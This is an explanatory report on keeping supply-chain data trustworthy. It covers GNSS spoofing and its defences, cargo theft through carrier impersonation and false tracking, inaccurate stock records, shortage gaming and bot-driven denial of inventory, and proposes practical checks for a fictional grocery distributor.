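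Extra GPS receivers can make a majority vote worse. If a ship has one GPS receiver, a radar fix and a visual fix, a counterfeit GPS signal makes only one of the three positions false, so the majority is still right. With two more GPS receivers, the same signal makes three of the five positions false, and the majority is wrong. The crew should therefore combine the three receivers into one vote before comparing it with the radar and visual fixes.

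The proof assumes that the ship's motion follows a known linear rule, that the same sensors are false throughout, and that honest sensors have no random error. The readings must also be enough to determine the ship's state when every sensor is honest. Real ships turn, drift with currents and carry imperfect instruments. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the theory to noisy sensors, where small errors make an honest reading harder to distinguish from a false one. A general guarantee requires an honest majority, but even that may not be enough in practice.

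Finding the false sensors is a separate problem. The most capable method looks for the smallest set of sensors that could explain the disagreement, but the number of sets to try grows very quickly with the number of sensors. Fawzi and colleagues also give a faster method that minimizes the total size of the disagreements, though it needs a stricter condition to guarantee the right answer. When several sensors measure the same number, this method gives the median of their readings, which can still be wrong if most of the readings are false.

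### Signals a receiver can check, and backups for when they fail

A ship can also detect some false signals before they reach its AIS unit. Galileo's signature service is called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026), by the service's manager at the EU's space agency, describes how it works. A satellite sends its navigation data with short codes, or *tags*, that it calculates using a key it has not yet revealed. It reveals the key later, and the receiver uses it to check the tags. By then it is too late to use the key for a forgery, provided the receiver has its own roughly correct clock. Each tag is 40 bits long, so a random guess has about one chance in a trillion of matching.

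Galileo's OSNMA check covers the data in the signal, such as the satellite's orbit, but not the arrival time that gives the distance to the satellite. A signal can therefore pass the check and still produce a wrong position, though a failed check is a good reason to distrust the position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) acknowledges that the service does not prevent spoofing. A receiver that rejects a false signal still has to get its true position from another source.

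Every truck and bus newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must carry a tachograph (a device that records driving time) that supports OSNMA. At sea, Romania requires Galileo-authenticated positions on its new patrol vessels. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*, OSNMA coverage is close to worldwide, and many receivers need only new software to use it. OSNMA does not help an old ship's receiver that uses only GPS. Simon lists authentication of GPS navigation data as a future development.

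Another Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, is meant to close the gap in distance measurement by encrypting part of the ranging signal. Receivers can use it without storing secret keys. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that tests began in December 2025, with encryption across the whole constellation planned for 2026. Simon's 2026 presentation still treated the service as a future addition.

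Other satellites could provide a separate position. Starlink's internet satellites are numerous, move quickly and transmit fairly strong signals. As a satellite approaches or recedes, the frequency of its signal shifts, and a receiver can use that shift to estimate its own position or speed. The RNT Foundation's post *eLoran proposal in Canada, research in Europe* (2026) describes a European Space Agency project that plans to combine such signals with ground transmitters. The project is for small drones, so merchant ships will not be its first users.

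The ground transmitters belong to eLoran, a modern version of a radio navigation system from the Second World War. It uses powerful low-frequency signals that are much harder to drown out or imitate over a wide area than weak satellite signals. One station can supply the time, but a ship needs several in range to calculate its position. Older Loran systems still serve China, South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Russia, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

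Western countries mostly closed their land-based radio navigation systems after GPS arrived, and Britain is now leading the effort to bring them back. *eLoran Programme* (2025), a notice to possible suppliers from DSIT, the British science ministry, gives target dates of the start of 2028 for a first service and 2030 for a full one, but warns that these are not a firm commitment. RNTF's *UK MOD moving on eLoran* reports that Britain plans six fixed transmission sites. France has said it will join the effort, while Canada has only a proposal from a company executive. The British armed forces are developing a separate deployable system for April 2028, according to *UK armed forces better protected with new jamming proof navigation tech* (2026). Because RNTF is a campaign group, the government's target dates are a better guide to progress than the foundation's enthusiasm.

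Inertial navigation is available now and needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam or spoof it by radio. Its main weakness is that small errors accumulate. If a simple unit overstates acceleration by a thousandth of a metre per second squared, its position will be off by 180 metres after 10 minutes and by 720 metres after 20. Better units drift more slowly but cost more. Even a modest unit can expose a sudden 40-kilometre jump in the reported position, because it will not have registered that movement.

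| Technology | What it can detect | What it can replace | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSNMA | Galileo data that is forged or altered | Nothing | In service since July 2025, for compatible receivers |
| Signal Authentication Service | A false distance measurement | Nothing | Tests began in December 2025; full encryption planned within 2026 |
| Starlink and similar signals | A GNSS position that disagrees with them | Position or speed | Research |
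| eLoran | A GNSS position that disagrees with it | Position within range of several stations; time from one | Loran-type services in parts of Asia and Russia; British service planned from 2028 |
| Inertial navigation | A jump that the ship did not make | Position for a limited time | Available, with accuracy that depends on the unit |

The distributor cannot install any of this on a ship it does not own. It can ask shipping lines which receivers their ships use and whether the crew gets an alarm when GNSS data conflicts with another instrument's reading. If two lines charge similar rates, the distributor can use the answers to choose between them. But AIS broadcasts a position without proof that the receiver authenticated it, so the distributor would still need the terminal's record to confirm that the ship has arrived.

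## Verifying where trucks and cargo are

The terminal's staff can confirm that a container of prawns left the port on a truck, but the distributor may have no similar witness until the truck reaches its destination. During the trip, the distributor relies on messages from companies whose staff it may never have met.

### How one company's word becomes the next one's

Suppose the distributor sells a $70,000 load of prawns to a customer in another state. It hires a *freight broker*, a company that finds trucks for shippers. The broker lists the load on a *load board*, an online marketplace where carriers bid for work. It looks up the winning carrier's registration and insurance, then sends the pickup details. At the warehouse, a driver quotes the load number and leaves with the goods. A tracker or the driver's phone reports the truck's position, and at the end someone sends a confirmation of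 delivery.

Each step often relies on the one before without independently checking it. The warehouse hands over the goods because the driver knows the load number. The driver knows it because the broker sent it to the carrier, and the broker sent it because the carrier's profile looked genuine. If the profile was false, the goods can be stolen even when every later step goes to plan. Checks that all rely on the same profile give no more assurance than a single check, just as a counterfeit signal can mislead all three of a ship's GPS receivers.

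Thieves exploited this long before AI agents began booking trucks. Fortune (2015) described a father and son who ran a string of cover companies over 14 years, starting a new one whenever the old one came under suspicion. Brokers learned to prefer carriers with low federal registration numbers because the government issues them in order, so a low number suggests a long history. *Fictitious pickups*, in which someone collects a load by posing as a legitimate carrier, fell in 2014 after rising since 2005. Hidden GPS trackers were part of the response to these thefts.

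A carrier's long history is now weaker evidence that it can be trusted. Some thieves have acquired reputable carriers and booked loads under their names with no intention of delivering them, according to Verisk (2026), an analytics company whose CargoNet business collects reports of cargo theft. Others take over a real company's accounts. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) warned that these thieves have also changed carriers' contact details in the federal register. A broker who calls the number listed there may reach the thief. The real carrier may not find out until a broker asks about a missing load.

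The FBI's warning signs include business emails from free accounts or from addresses that differ slightly from a company's real one, new forwarding rules in a mailbox, calls about shipments that the company never authorized, and a change of delivery address after pickup. Verisk points out that changing the delivery address after pickup can bypass controls that check only the choice of carrier.

### The tequila that seemed to reach Pennsylvania

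In November 2024, two trucks left Laredo, Texas, with 24,000 bottles of Santo Tequila worth more than $1 million. They were due at the company's warehouse in Lansdale, Pennsylvania, on Wednesday. According to CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year*, the company's logistics provider first reported a water pump fault, then on Friday forwarded a video of a broken-down truck. Tracking showed the truck near Washington, D.C., on the expected route. On Monday, tracking showed it within a couple of miles of the warehouse, but no truck came.

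The thieves had sent both loads to Los Angeles. The logistics provider had hired a trucking company, which passed the work to two others that turned out to be fake. The fake companies hired drivers who believed the job was legitimate. Police traced one driver, and his information led them to 11,000 of the bottles a few weeks after the theft. Police never found the second load or the thieves.

The repair messages, the video and the position agreed with one another, but all were false. Dan Butkus, the tequila company's chief executive, said the GPS signal was "spoofed or emulated", according to Transport Topics' *Guy Fieri's Tequila Stolen in Double Brokering Scheme*. Those are different faults, because an emulated position can come from software, with no receiver on the truck. A receiver that authenticates satellite signals might therefore help against spoofing but would do nothing about emulation.

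The false position also gave the thieves time. From Wednesday to Monday, the company thought the delivery was late and did not look for stolen cargo. Ordering software in the same situation would have kept counting the bottles as on order and not bought replacements. Just before the holiday season, Butkus's company lost a special tequila that had taken more than three years to make, and it laid off staff.

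### The Antwerp containers

Thieves can also take cargo by finding out where it really is, without falsifying its position. Between 2011 and 2013, drug traffickers hid cocaine and heroin in legitimate containers bound for the Belgian port of Antwerp. Hackers working for them broke into the computers of companies at the port and obtained the containers' locations and release details. The traffickers' drivers could then collect a container before its rightful owner arrived. Port workers became suspicious when whole containers went missing, and Europol, the EU's police agency, publicized the case in 2013.

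The location and release details in the port's records could be accurate and still help the traffickers. The weakness was the assumption that anyone with those details worked for the owner. A grocery importer with no connection to drugs faces the same weakness, because traffickers may choose its container.

### Data-centre equipment in 2026

Demand for AI computing has made servers and chips attractive to thieves. According to Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, NBC News reported in October 2026 that thieves had taken more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June. One theft in Reno, Nevada, this year cost $38 million. The reported methods included hacking, phishing, ramming vehicles and spoofing GPS signals, but this list does not show how many loads thieves took by spoofing.

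In one of these cases, a truck collected six pallets of Nvidia hardware, reportedly worth $11.4 million, in Oakland on 29 August for delivery to Fort Worth, Texas. The truck carried a food transport company's logo and made several stops lasting hours before investigators lost track of it in Southern California. Brink (2026) reports in *$11.4 million in NVIDIA hardware vanishes during shipment from California to Texas* that the victim reported the theft on 13 September, 15 days after the pickup. Police have not confirmed the value, named the carrier or established whether anyone impersonated one. The long stops were a warning sign, but nothing made public suggests that the truck's position data was false.

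Other cargo thieves do not need to deceive anyone. In September, thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, overnight from the warehouse of PlusAI, a self-driving truck company. They broke the trailers open, found 40,000 pounds of sand that the company used as test weight, and left them. Police recovered both trailers after an employee's friend happened to see them parked (Rogelberg, 2026, *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*). After a $15 million theft in Reno in July 2025, the empty trailer turned up two weeks later about 280 miles away (Fortune, 2026).

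Totals for thefts of this equipment vary by source. Brink cites reports of nearly $111 million in stolen data-centre freight, while the risk-management firm Overhaul counts more than $150 million in stolen AI equipment since it began tracking. These figures probably include some of the same thefts, so adding them would overstate the loss. Overhaul also found that the number of AI-related thefts has risen 34% since 2024 and the value stolen by more than 110%, so the average value per theft has grown by more than half.

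### What the theft figures count

Across all kinds of cargo, CargoNet recorded fewer incidents in the United States and Canada in 2026 but much larger losses.

| Quarter of 2026 | Incidents | Change from a year earlier | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 767 | −5.3% | $131.6 million |
| April to June | 677 | −26% | $304.6 million |
| July to September | 547 | −33% | $230.1 million |

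The third-quarter loss figure comes from *Fewer cargo thefts, bigger losses* (Guthrie, 2026). For the first nine months, *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (FleetOwner, 2026) gives total losses of $718.9 million, up 39%, and an average of $448,456 per theft with a documented value, up about 72%. The nine-month total nearly matched Verisk's figure of almost $725 million for all of 2025.

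A few huge thefts raise the average a lot. If the nine-month total and average cover the same thefts, there were about 1,600, and one $38 million load would add roughly $24,000 to the average. The increase therefore doesn't show that a grocery distributor's own loads are 72% more at risk. In the second quarter, thefts of drinks and mixed groceries fell by 36 compared with a year earlier, although seafood thefts rose by 11.

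Fictitious pickups rose from 18% of incidents in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later because other kinds of theft declined faster. Total incidents fell by a third, so the number of fictitious pickups also fell, from roughly 147 to 137.

CargoNet can count only what companies report, and some report late. The three quarterly losses add up to about $666 million, $53 million less than the nine-month total, probably because CargoNet later received more reports or revised some values. CargoNet confirmed only 2,646 of the 3,594 events it recorded in 2025 as cargo thefts. The figures also leave out most of the harm a theft does to a business, such as the tequila company's lost holiday sales.

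The American Trucking Associations gives a far larger estimate of the cost to the economy, up to $35 billion a year. At the group's average loss of just over $200,000, that would require about 175,000 thefts a year. The estimate must therefore include many unreported thefts, costs well beyond the stolen goods, or both, which makes it a poor basis for deciding how much one company should spend on checks.

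None of these totals shows how often thieves falsify a tracker. CargoNet's second-quarter report counts 378 events as theft and 158 as fictitious pickups but gives no figure for false tracking. Among the thefts described here, only the tequila case has a named victim who reported a false position, and his statement doesn't establish how it was falsified. Identity fraud is much better documented. It is central to a Verisk account of a June 2026 Manhattan indictment over nearly $5 million in goods, and to a separate $12 million case that Brink mentions. The identity-fraud figures may include some spoofing, because a theft with both a false carrier and a false position could count as a fictitious pickup. On the public evidence, though, the distributor should prioritize verifying who is collecting the load over verifying the position its tracker reports.

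### Checks from booking to delivery

The distributor can add five checks in the order that a load meets them. The times below are rough assumptions for this fictional company.

**Confirming the carrier.** Before releasing the load number, staff call the carrier on a number that was on file before this booking. Verisk recommends such call-backs. A number from the latest email is not safe to use, nor is one from the federal register if someone has recently changed the entry. The call takes about 10 minutes. If thieves have hijacked the carrier's account, the real carrier will say that it never booked the load.

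The call fails if thieves have bought the carrier, because they will answer the phone. If a carrier's ownership, insurance or contact details change, staff should therefore hold its next load until someone has investigated the change. A new carrier with no number on file may take a day or more to verify. The call also might not have exposed the tequila theft, because the carrier the logistics provider hired had accepted the job before passing it on. Staff need to ask whose truck will come as well as whether the booking is genuine.

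**Gate staff tie each pickup to a person and a vehicle.** They photograph the driver, licence, number plate and truck number, as the FBI advises, and compare them with what the carrier said on the phone. They also take the driver's own phone number. If the details differ, staff hold the load until the carrier explains why. The check takes about five minutes, and FleetOwner's *Holiday-season cargo theft surges as thieves expand tactics and target high-demand freight* (2025) lists slowing down at pickup among the most effective defences.

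In the tequila case, this check could have shown that neither truck belonged to the company the logistics provider had hired. With the drivers' phone numbers, someone could also have called them when the repair messages began. The drivers had no reason to lie and would have said they were going to Los Angeles. In Oakland, a food company's logo on a truck collecting computer hardware was at least a reason to ask questions, though carriers haul different kinds of goods.

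**Other records can help check a tracker's position.** A mobile network can estimate where a device is from the masts it connects to, without using its GPS position. The estimate may be off by kilometres, but that is accurate enough to tell Washington from Los Angeles, about 3,700 kilometres away. But if the device is not on the truck, the two positions can agree and still be wrong about the cargo. A toll or weigh-station record tied to the number plate avoids this problem because it places the vehicle itself on a road at a particular time.

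Software can compare the tracker's reported location with mobile network data in seconds, if the distributor has arranged access and the driver has agreed. Toll records may take days to arrive, and some routes have no tolls. These records would have been most useful in the tequila case, where the company had five days between the expected delivery and the last false report. They are much less useful against thieves who unload a truck an hour after pickup.

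**A missing position should raise an alarm.** Dispatch software should flag a gap in a truck's track instead of filling it with an estimate, because a jammer may have caused the gap. The Mexican government once estimated that jammers were used in 85% of the country's cargo thefts. That older figure should not be used as a current American rate, but it shows why a missing position deserves attention. The software should also raise an alarm when a truck stops for a long time at an unplanned place, which could have drawn attention to the Oakland load while it was still on the road.

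Most alarms will have harmless causes. Suppose thieves take one load in 1,000, half of those loads go silent for an hour, and 2% of honest trips do the same because of poor coverage, a flat battery or a driver hiding from an employer. About one alarm in 41 will be a theft. The first response should be a 10-minute call to the driver, followed by a call to the police if the driver cannot be reached or gives answers that do not make sense. The check adds no time to a normal trip. It would have missed the tequila theft, because the tracker kept showing normal progress.

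**High-value goods should change hands only after physical confirmation.** At pickup, the distributor gives the driver the delivery address and a phone number directly, and asks the driver to call before accepting any change. At the destination, the customer's staff check the trailer number and count the goods before the software records a delivery. This adds about 15 minutes, or an overnight wait if the customer is closed. These steps give an honest driver a way to discover that a thief has redirected the load, which the tequila drivers apparently lacked. At a port, the terminal can similarly confirm the driver and truck with the container's owner before opening the gate. That could have stopped the Antwerp collections, even though the traffickers had the right release details.

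| Check | Added time | Case it could have caught | Case it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call a number already on file | 10 minutes; a day or more for a new carrier | Loads booked through a hijacked carrier account | A reputable carrier that thieves have bought |
| Match the driver and vehicle | 5 minutes | Tequila | A dishonest driver who works for the real carrier |
| Compare tracking records | Seconds for mobile data; days for some tolls | Tequila | A load that thieves move to another truck soon after pickup |
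| Investigate silence and long stops | 10 minutes per alarm | Oakland | Tequila |
| Confirm before handover | 15 minutes; overnight if the customer is closed | Tequila, Antwerp | The PlusAI trailers |

No check in the table would have protected the PlusAI trailers, because the thieves took them from a yard without impersonating anyone. Locks, guards and secure parking matter more against that kind of theft. They matter for ordinary freight too, since events CargoNet classed as theft outnumbered fictitious pickups by more than two to one in the second quarter of 2026.

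On a normal trip, the calls, photographs and handover add about 30 minutes of staff time, or $20 a load at $40 an hour. For a $70,000 load, the checks pay for themselves if they prevent one total loss in 3,500 trips. For a $2,000 load, they would have to prevent one in 100, so the distributor might keep only the gate photographs and the automatic alarms. It should set the threshold by the value on the invoice rather than the type of freight. Verisk found that computer equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight, with the same security as much cheaper goods.

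## Keeping stock and demand records accurate

After the customer's staff count a load of prawns off the truck, the number goes into a stock record. Software uses that record to decide when to buy more, and weeks may pass before anyone checks it against the shelf. If the record stops matching the shelf, the shop can run out of goods even though every delivery arrived safely.

Such mismatches are common even where nobody is cheating. DeHoratius and Raman (2008), in *Inventory Record Inaccuracy*, examined nearly 370,000 stock records from 37 stores of one retailer and found that 65% were wrong. Many of the errors were probably small. Kang and Gershwin (2004), in *Information Inaccuracy in Inventory Systems*, cite an earlier report on what appears to be the same data, in which 20% of records were off by six units or more. They also describe a global retailer whose records were exactly right for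 51% of products in an average store and within five units for 76%.

*On the measurement of inventory record inaccuracies* (Glock, Syntetos and Rekik, 2025) puts the share of products with wrong records at 50% to 70%. That range comes from studies published between 2005 and 2019, including DeHoratius and Raman's, so it does not show whether records have improved since.

Stock records become inaccurate for mundane reasons. People steal goods, food spoils, and workers misplace or mislabel boxes. A cashier in a hurry may scan one tin of soup twice instead of scanning two tins of different flavours that cost the same. The customer pays the right amount, but the stock record is now one tin too low for the scanned flavour and one too high for the other.

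### An empty shelf that never triggers an order

Suppose a shop's record shows 30 bags of prawns, but its freezer holds none and nothing is on order. The reorder point is 20 bags. With no prawns to sell, the till records no sales, so the record stays at 30 and the software places no order. This repeats every day until someone looks in the freezer. The 30 bags are *phantom stock*, goods that appear in the records but are not physically there.

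Smaller errors delay orders instead of preventing them. If the shop's record includes 15 phantom bags, it falls to the reorder level of 20 when only 5 real bags are left. The shop then has 5 bags to last until the delivery arrives, instead of the 20 it planned on.

Kang and Gershwin's simulation shows how small, unrecorded stock losses can leave a shop unable to meet demand. The simulated shop sells about 10 units a day, orders 50 more when its inventory position falls to 41, and waits three days for delivery. With accurate records, it failed to meet 0.5% of demand over a year. When one unit disappeared unrecorded for every 100 that customers wanted, it failed to meet 17%. At 2.4 units per 100, it failed to meet more than half.

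The losses do so much damage because they add up. The reorder point of 41 covers 30 units of sales during the three-day wait for a delivery, plus a reserve of 11. A loss of a tenth of a unit a day uses up that reserve after 110 days, and from then on the shop often runs out before a delivery arrives. At loss rates slightly above 1%, the record drifts so far above the real stock that ordering stops before the year ends.

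Lost sales in the simulation could be ten to twenty times the quantity stolen, but the ratio is smaller when both losses are measured in dollars. Suppose each unit costs the shop $6 and sells for $8. Over a year, thieves take about 36 units, which cost the shop roughly $220. The shop also misses about 620 sales, which would have earned it about $1,240 in profit.

Shops with faster deliveries did worse in the simulation. When goods arrived immediately, a 1% loss left three-quarters of demand unmet, and ordering stopped after 95 days on average. Fast delivery had allowed these shops to set a low reorder point, so less phantom stock was enough to keep recorded stock above that point. The prawn chain took a similar risk when it cut its safety stock because it trusted its ship-tracking feed.

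Holding a larger reserve to cover unrecorded losses is expensive. To keep missed demand at 0.5%, the simulated shop had to raise its reorder point from 41 to 73 units when losses were 1%, and to 145 when they were 3%. These increases of 32 and 104 units are close to a full year's losses, about 37 and 110 units, because nothing corrected the stock record during the year. Counting the stock every six months should roughly halve the reserve the shop needs.

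### Choosing what to count

Kang and Gershwin found that two counts a year greatly reduced shortages. They also tested a method that needs no counting, in which the software subtracts the average expected loss from the record every day. This worked very well when the estimate was right, and it prevented ordering from stopping permanently. But when the estimate was two percentage points too high, average stock more than doubled, and when it was too low, shortages rose quickly. Radio tags that let the software measure the real stock gave the best results, although the simulation assumed the tags worked perfectly.

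Sales data can show which items need a count. *Retail Inventory Management When Records Are Inaccurate* (2008) describes a tool that estimates the probability of each possible stock level instead of relying on a single figure, and updates those probabilities as sales come in. An item that normally sells every day but stops selling is probably missing from the shelf.

A simplified version uses Bayes' rule. Let *p* be the chance that the shelf was already empty before sales stopped, λ the item's average daily sales, and *n* the number of days without a sale. If customers arrive independently of one another, the chance that the shelf is empty is

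*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>)

The table assumes that *p* is 5%.

| Days without a sale | Chance of an empty shelf if the item sells 4 a day | Chance if it sells one every 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 74% | 6% |
| 2 | 99% | 7% |
| 20 | Almost 100% | 74% |

One quiet day is enough reason to check the fast seller. A three-minute check costs $2 at $40 an hour. With a margin of $2 a unit, the shop loses an expected $5.92 a day by leaving the shelf unchecked. For the slow seller, the expected loss after one quiet day is about two cents a day.

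Kang and Gershwin also tested an automatic version, which resets the record to zero on any day without sales. It helped in their simulation because the item almost never had a day without demand. For slow sellers, the reset would often be wrong, and the software would order goods the shop already had. Sending a person to look avoids that mistake and also reveals other reasons sales may have stopped, such as a wrong price or a blocked aisle.

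Targeting counts by item makes more sense than sending auditors to the stores with the most errors. DeHoratius and Raman found that only 2.7% of the variation in record errors was between stores, compared with 26.4% between product categories. Most of the rest was between items in the same store and category. Sales-based checks will still miss an item with some phantom stock and a few real units left, so the shop also needs to count everything occasionally.

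Staff should write down whether each record was too high or too low, because a record that is too high prevents needed orders, while one that is too low leads to unnecessary ones. Glock and colleagues reviewed 37 papers that measured record errors and found that only 9 of the 47 measures in them showed the direction of the error. The most common kind of measure only classed each record as right or wrong. If a product's record is too high at nearly every count, theft or spoilage is a more likely cause than random scanning mistakes. Kang and Gershwin report an eight-week test of one top-selling product in dozens of stores. The test began with every record corrected, and by the end the records exceeded the real stock by an average of 5% of sales.

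### Buyers who order more than they need

A shop's order also becomes part of its supplier's demand record, and in a shortage the shop has a reason to order more than it needs. Suppose the grocery distributor has 600 cases of prawns and three shops need 300 each. If the distributor divides the stock in proportion to orders and every shop orders what it needs, each gets 200 cases. If one shop orders 600 instead, it gets 300 and the other two get 150 each. If the others then order 600 as well, each shop gets 200 again, but the distributor now has orders for 1,800 cases when the shops need 900. Software that forecasts from those orders may buy twice as much as it should.

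*The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes several cases of this *shortage gaming*. When Hewlett-Packard rationed one of its laser printers, orders surged, and managers could not tell how many were real until the company lifted the limits and resellers cancelled. The excess stock and unnecessary capacity cost millions of dollars. Motorola's distributors, remembering two Christmases of shortages, ordered far too many phones at the end of 1994. Motorola reported record earnings, but its shares fell almost 10% once investors realized that dealers had more phones than they could sell.

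*Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (1997), a companion paper by the same researchers, argues that orders can mislead suppliers in this way even when every buyer acts rationally. Training buyers would not help much, because they have not misjudged anything. The supplier has to change the rules that reward buyers for exaggerating their orders.

Systematic evidence came much later, when *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) examined 73 stores of a Chinese supermarket chain over 1,370 days. On a typical day, a store had a 9.6% chance of ordering a given product. When the central warehouse's stock of that product was in its lowest tenth, the chance rose by about a third, to 12.8%. A busy week could explain part of the difference, since it drains the warehouse and also makes stores order more. But in the paper's full model of the stores' decisions, rushes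 to order scarce products still increase its measures of the bullwhip effect by 6% to 19%.

The stores were hoarding, which is harder to prevent than lying. The warehouse filled orders first come, first served, so a store that exaggerated its order would receive goods it did not want. These stores wanted the goods because they expected the warehouse to run out. Staff could see the warehouse's stock on the ordering screen, but the software that recommended orders did not use that figure. The rush therefore probably came from staff changing the recommendations, which they did for around 10% of orders.

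Lee and colleagues give the common advice that suppliers should share information about their stock and capacity, because buyers who know that plenty is available have no reason to exaggerate their needs. They acknowledge that this is not enough in a real shortage, and evidence from the Chinese stores suggests that sharing this information can even start a rush. The distributor could share its stock levels when supplies are good and tell each shop its guaranteed allocation when they are low.

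A distributor can base each shop's share of limited stock on past sales instead of current orders, as General Motors has long done. If three shops sold equal amounts last season and 600 cases are available, each gets 200 whatever it orders, so a shop gains nothing by exaggerating its order. Applying the limit before stock runs out should also reduce the advantage of ordering early. The rule is unfair to a growing shop, and a new shop has no sales history, so the distributor would need to hold back some stock for them.

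Cancellation fees discourage false orders by making them costly. Suppose the shop that ordered 600 cases receives 300 and cancels the rest. By exaggerating, it got 100 extra cases, worth $2,000 at a margin of $20 each. A fee of $10 per cancelled case would cost it $3,000, so ordering honestly would have been more profitable. But the fee also penalizes an honest shop whose customers stop buying. The distributor should waive the fee when its own late delivery caused the cancellation.

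### What went wrong at Cisco

The networking company Cisco is often cited as an example of the losses false orders can cause, but the cause of its loss is disputed. In April 2001, Cisco (2001) announced 8,500 job cuts and an expected charge of about $2.5 billion for excess stock. Its finance chief said the company had kept adding inventory because demand exceeded expectations through most of 2000, and then demand dropped suddenly. In its annual report, Cisco (2001) put the charge at $2.25 billion, later reduced by $187 million, and said it had stocked up on components because they had been scarce.

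Erica Plambeck, a Stanford professor, told MHL News that duplicate orders had made Cisco's loss much larger. Customers tired of waiting had ordered the same equipment from several distributors, intending to keep whichever arrived first, and Cisco counted the duplicates as demand. Its information systems were supposed to give managers real-time data and detect slight changes in the market, but real-time data could not help if the orders overstated demand.

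Plambeck and her co-author Mor Armony built a model with one manufacturer and two distributors to show how the mistake compounds. A manufacturer that counts duplicates as sales overestimates demand. When customers cancel the duplicates, the manufacturer also concludes that customers won't wait long. Both errors lead it to build more capacity, 20% too much in one example. Plambeck called the model "not very realistic", so it supports the mechanism but gives no estimate of Cisco's losses from it.

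SupplyChainBrain's *Risky Business at Cisco Systems* offers another explanation, that Cisco relied on forecasting software that wrongly assumed growth. All three accounts could be partly right. A real fall in demand shortens waiting times, which leads customers to cancel their duplicate orders, so both changes would appear in the order book together. Separating them would require knowing how many of the cancelled orders duplicated ones that another distributor had filled, and none of the accounts gives that number.

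A supplier can look for such duplicate orders by asking distributors to name the final customer on large orders. It can also forecast from what resellers actually sell. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Apple already required that data in their contracts in the 1990s, according to Lee and colleagues. Some companies have stopped relying on order data. Plambeck said that Intel and other chipmakers considered it irrelevant because they could not distinguish duplicates from true demand.

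### Baskets and bookings without a buyer

Someone can create false demand online without placing an order. Many websites reserve an item while the shopper decides whether to pay. *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory*, from the web-security organization OWASP, defines *denial of inventory* as holding limited stock this way without ever buying it, which makes it unavailable to real customers. The person holding the stock may want to send shoppers to a competitor, resell scarce goods at a higher price or push the seller into lowering its prices.

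*When Features Gets Exploited*, by Chiapponi, Fontana and colleagues at Amadeus, which runs booking systems for airlines, describes an attack from May 2022. Automated requests kept reserving seats on one flight and renewing the reservations as they expired. The attack was visible in the airline's overall figures because bookings for groups of six, normally rare, jumped that week. Amadeus limited bookings to four people, but the false reservations continued in groups of four, and larger real groups had to split their bookings. Rules that blocked the source of the requests worked for an average of 5.3 hours before the attackers adapted. The false reservations stopped two days before departure.

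A retailer's software may respond to false holds by ordering more stock, which an airline cannot do with seats. Cloudflare warns that bots placing goods in baskets without buying them can trigger unnecessary restocking. It sells protection against these bots and names no affected retailer, but the warning is plausible. Suppose an online grocer has 800 bags of prawns, nothing on order and a reorder point of 600, and bots place 300 bags in baskets. If the software subtracts those bags as goods owed to customers, the inventory position falls to 500 and the software orders more. If it subtracts only paid orders, the position stays at 800.

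The grocer should therefore keep unpaid baskets out of its reordering calculation, even if it hides those items from other shoppers for a few minutes. A deposit would also make false holds expensive. If the grocer took a $2 deposit on each bag and kept it whenever a half-hour hold expired, an attacker would have to pay $28,800 to keep 300 bags off sale for a day. Ordinary shoppers abandon baskets too, and many would resent paying to fill one, so deposits are better suited to bulk reservations and scarce goods.

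False demand can also move vehicles. On 1 September 2022, attackers used the taxi service Yandex Taxi to send cars to the same part of Moscow. Yandex said the attack affected "several dozen drivers" (quoted by Newsweek), though a widely shared post claimed that the attackers had summoned every available taxi. *Hacked Russian Taxi App Orders Dozens of Cabs to the Same Address* (Holderith, 2022) cites Russian media reports of traffic delays of 40 minutes to two hours. Yandex said drivers lost about 40 minutes (quoted by TaxiPoint), which would total about 33 hours of work if 50 drivers were involved.

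Nobody claimed responsibility, and some people speculated that the attack was connected to the war in Ukraine. The false orders became obvious when drivers arrived and found no passengers. Yandex said it had detected and stopped the orders, though too late to prevent the traffic jam. It promised to settle the drivers' compensation and to change its dispatch algorithm, but didn't explain how the algorithm would change. One sensible change would be to require confirmation or a deposit when many requests for one place arrive together. The end of a concert would trigger the same check, but real passengers could confirm in seconds.

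### Staff who change the records

Employees can falsify records, often to hide a theft. The manager of a post office in DeWitt, New York, admitted when he pleaded guilty that between January 2021 and March 2023 he stole stamps worth $81,553.94, about $3,000 a month, and falsified postal records to conceal the thefts. A federal court sentenced him to six months in prison in October 2025, according to USPS OIG's *Former DeWitt Post Office Station Manager Sentenced for Fraud* (2025).

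How a false entry affects ordering depends on which record the employee changes.

| False entry | Effect on the stock record | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A count that includes stolen goods | Too high; orders go out late or not at all | A second count by someone else |
| A write-off of stolen goods as damaged | Correct, so ordering continues normally | A photograph or disposal receipt |
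| A return that never happened | Too high, and the company also pays a refund | A scan at the returns desk |
| A receipt for goods that never arrived | Too high, and the company may pay the supplier | The carrier's delivery record |

A company that looks only for phantom stock will miss a false write-off, which would not leave an empty shelf. *Reconciliation*, the comparison of records that should agree, covers more of these cases. Suppose a shop starts the week with 200 bags of prawns. Its records show 500 received, 15 returned, 450 sold and 10 thrown away, so it should have 255. A count finds 220. The carrier's record shows that only 480 bags arrived, which explains 20 of the missing 35. The returns desk scanned none of the 15 returns, which explains the other 15. The manager now knows which two entries to investigate. Matching sales against card and cash payments would also show whether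 the figure of 450 sold is right, but it would not reveal that the cashier had scanned one flavour of soup twice.

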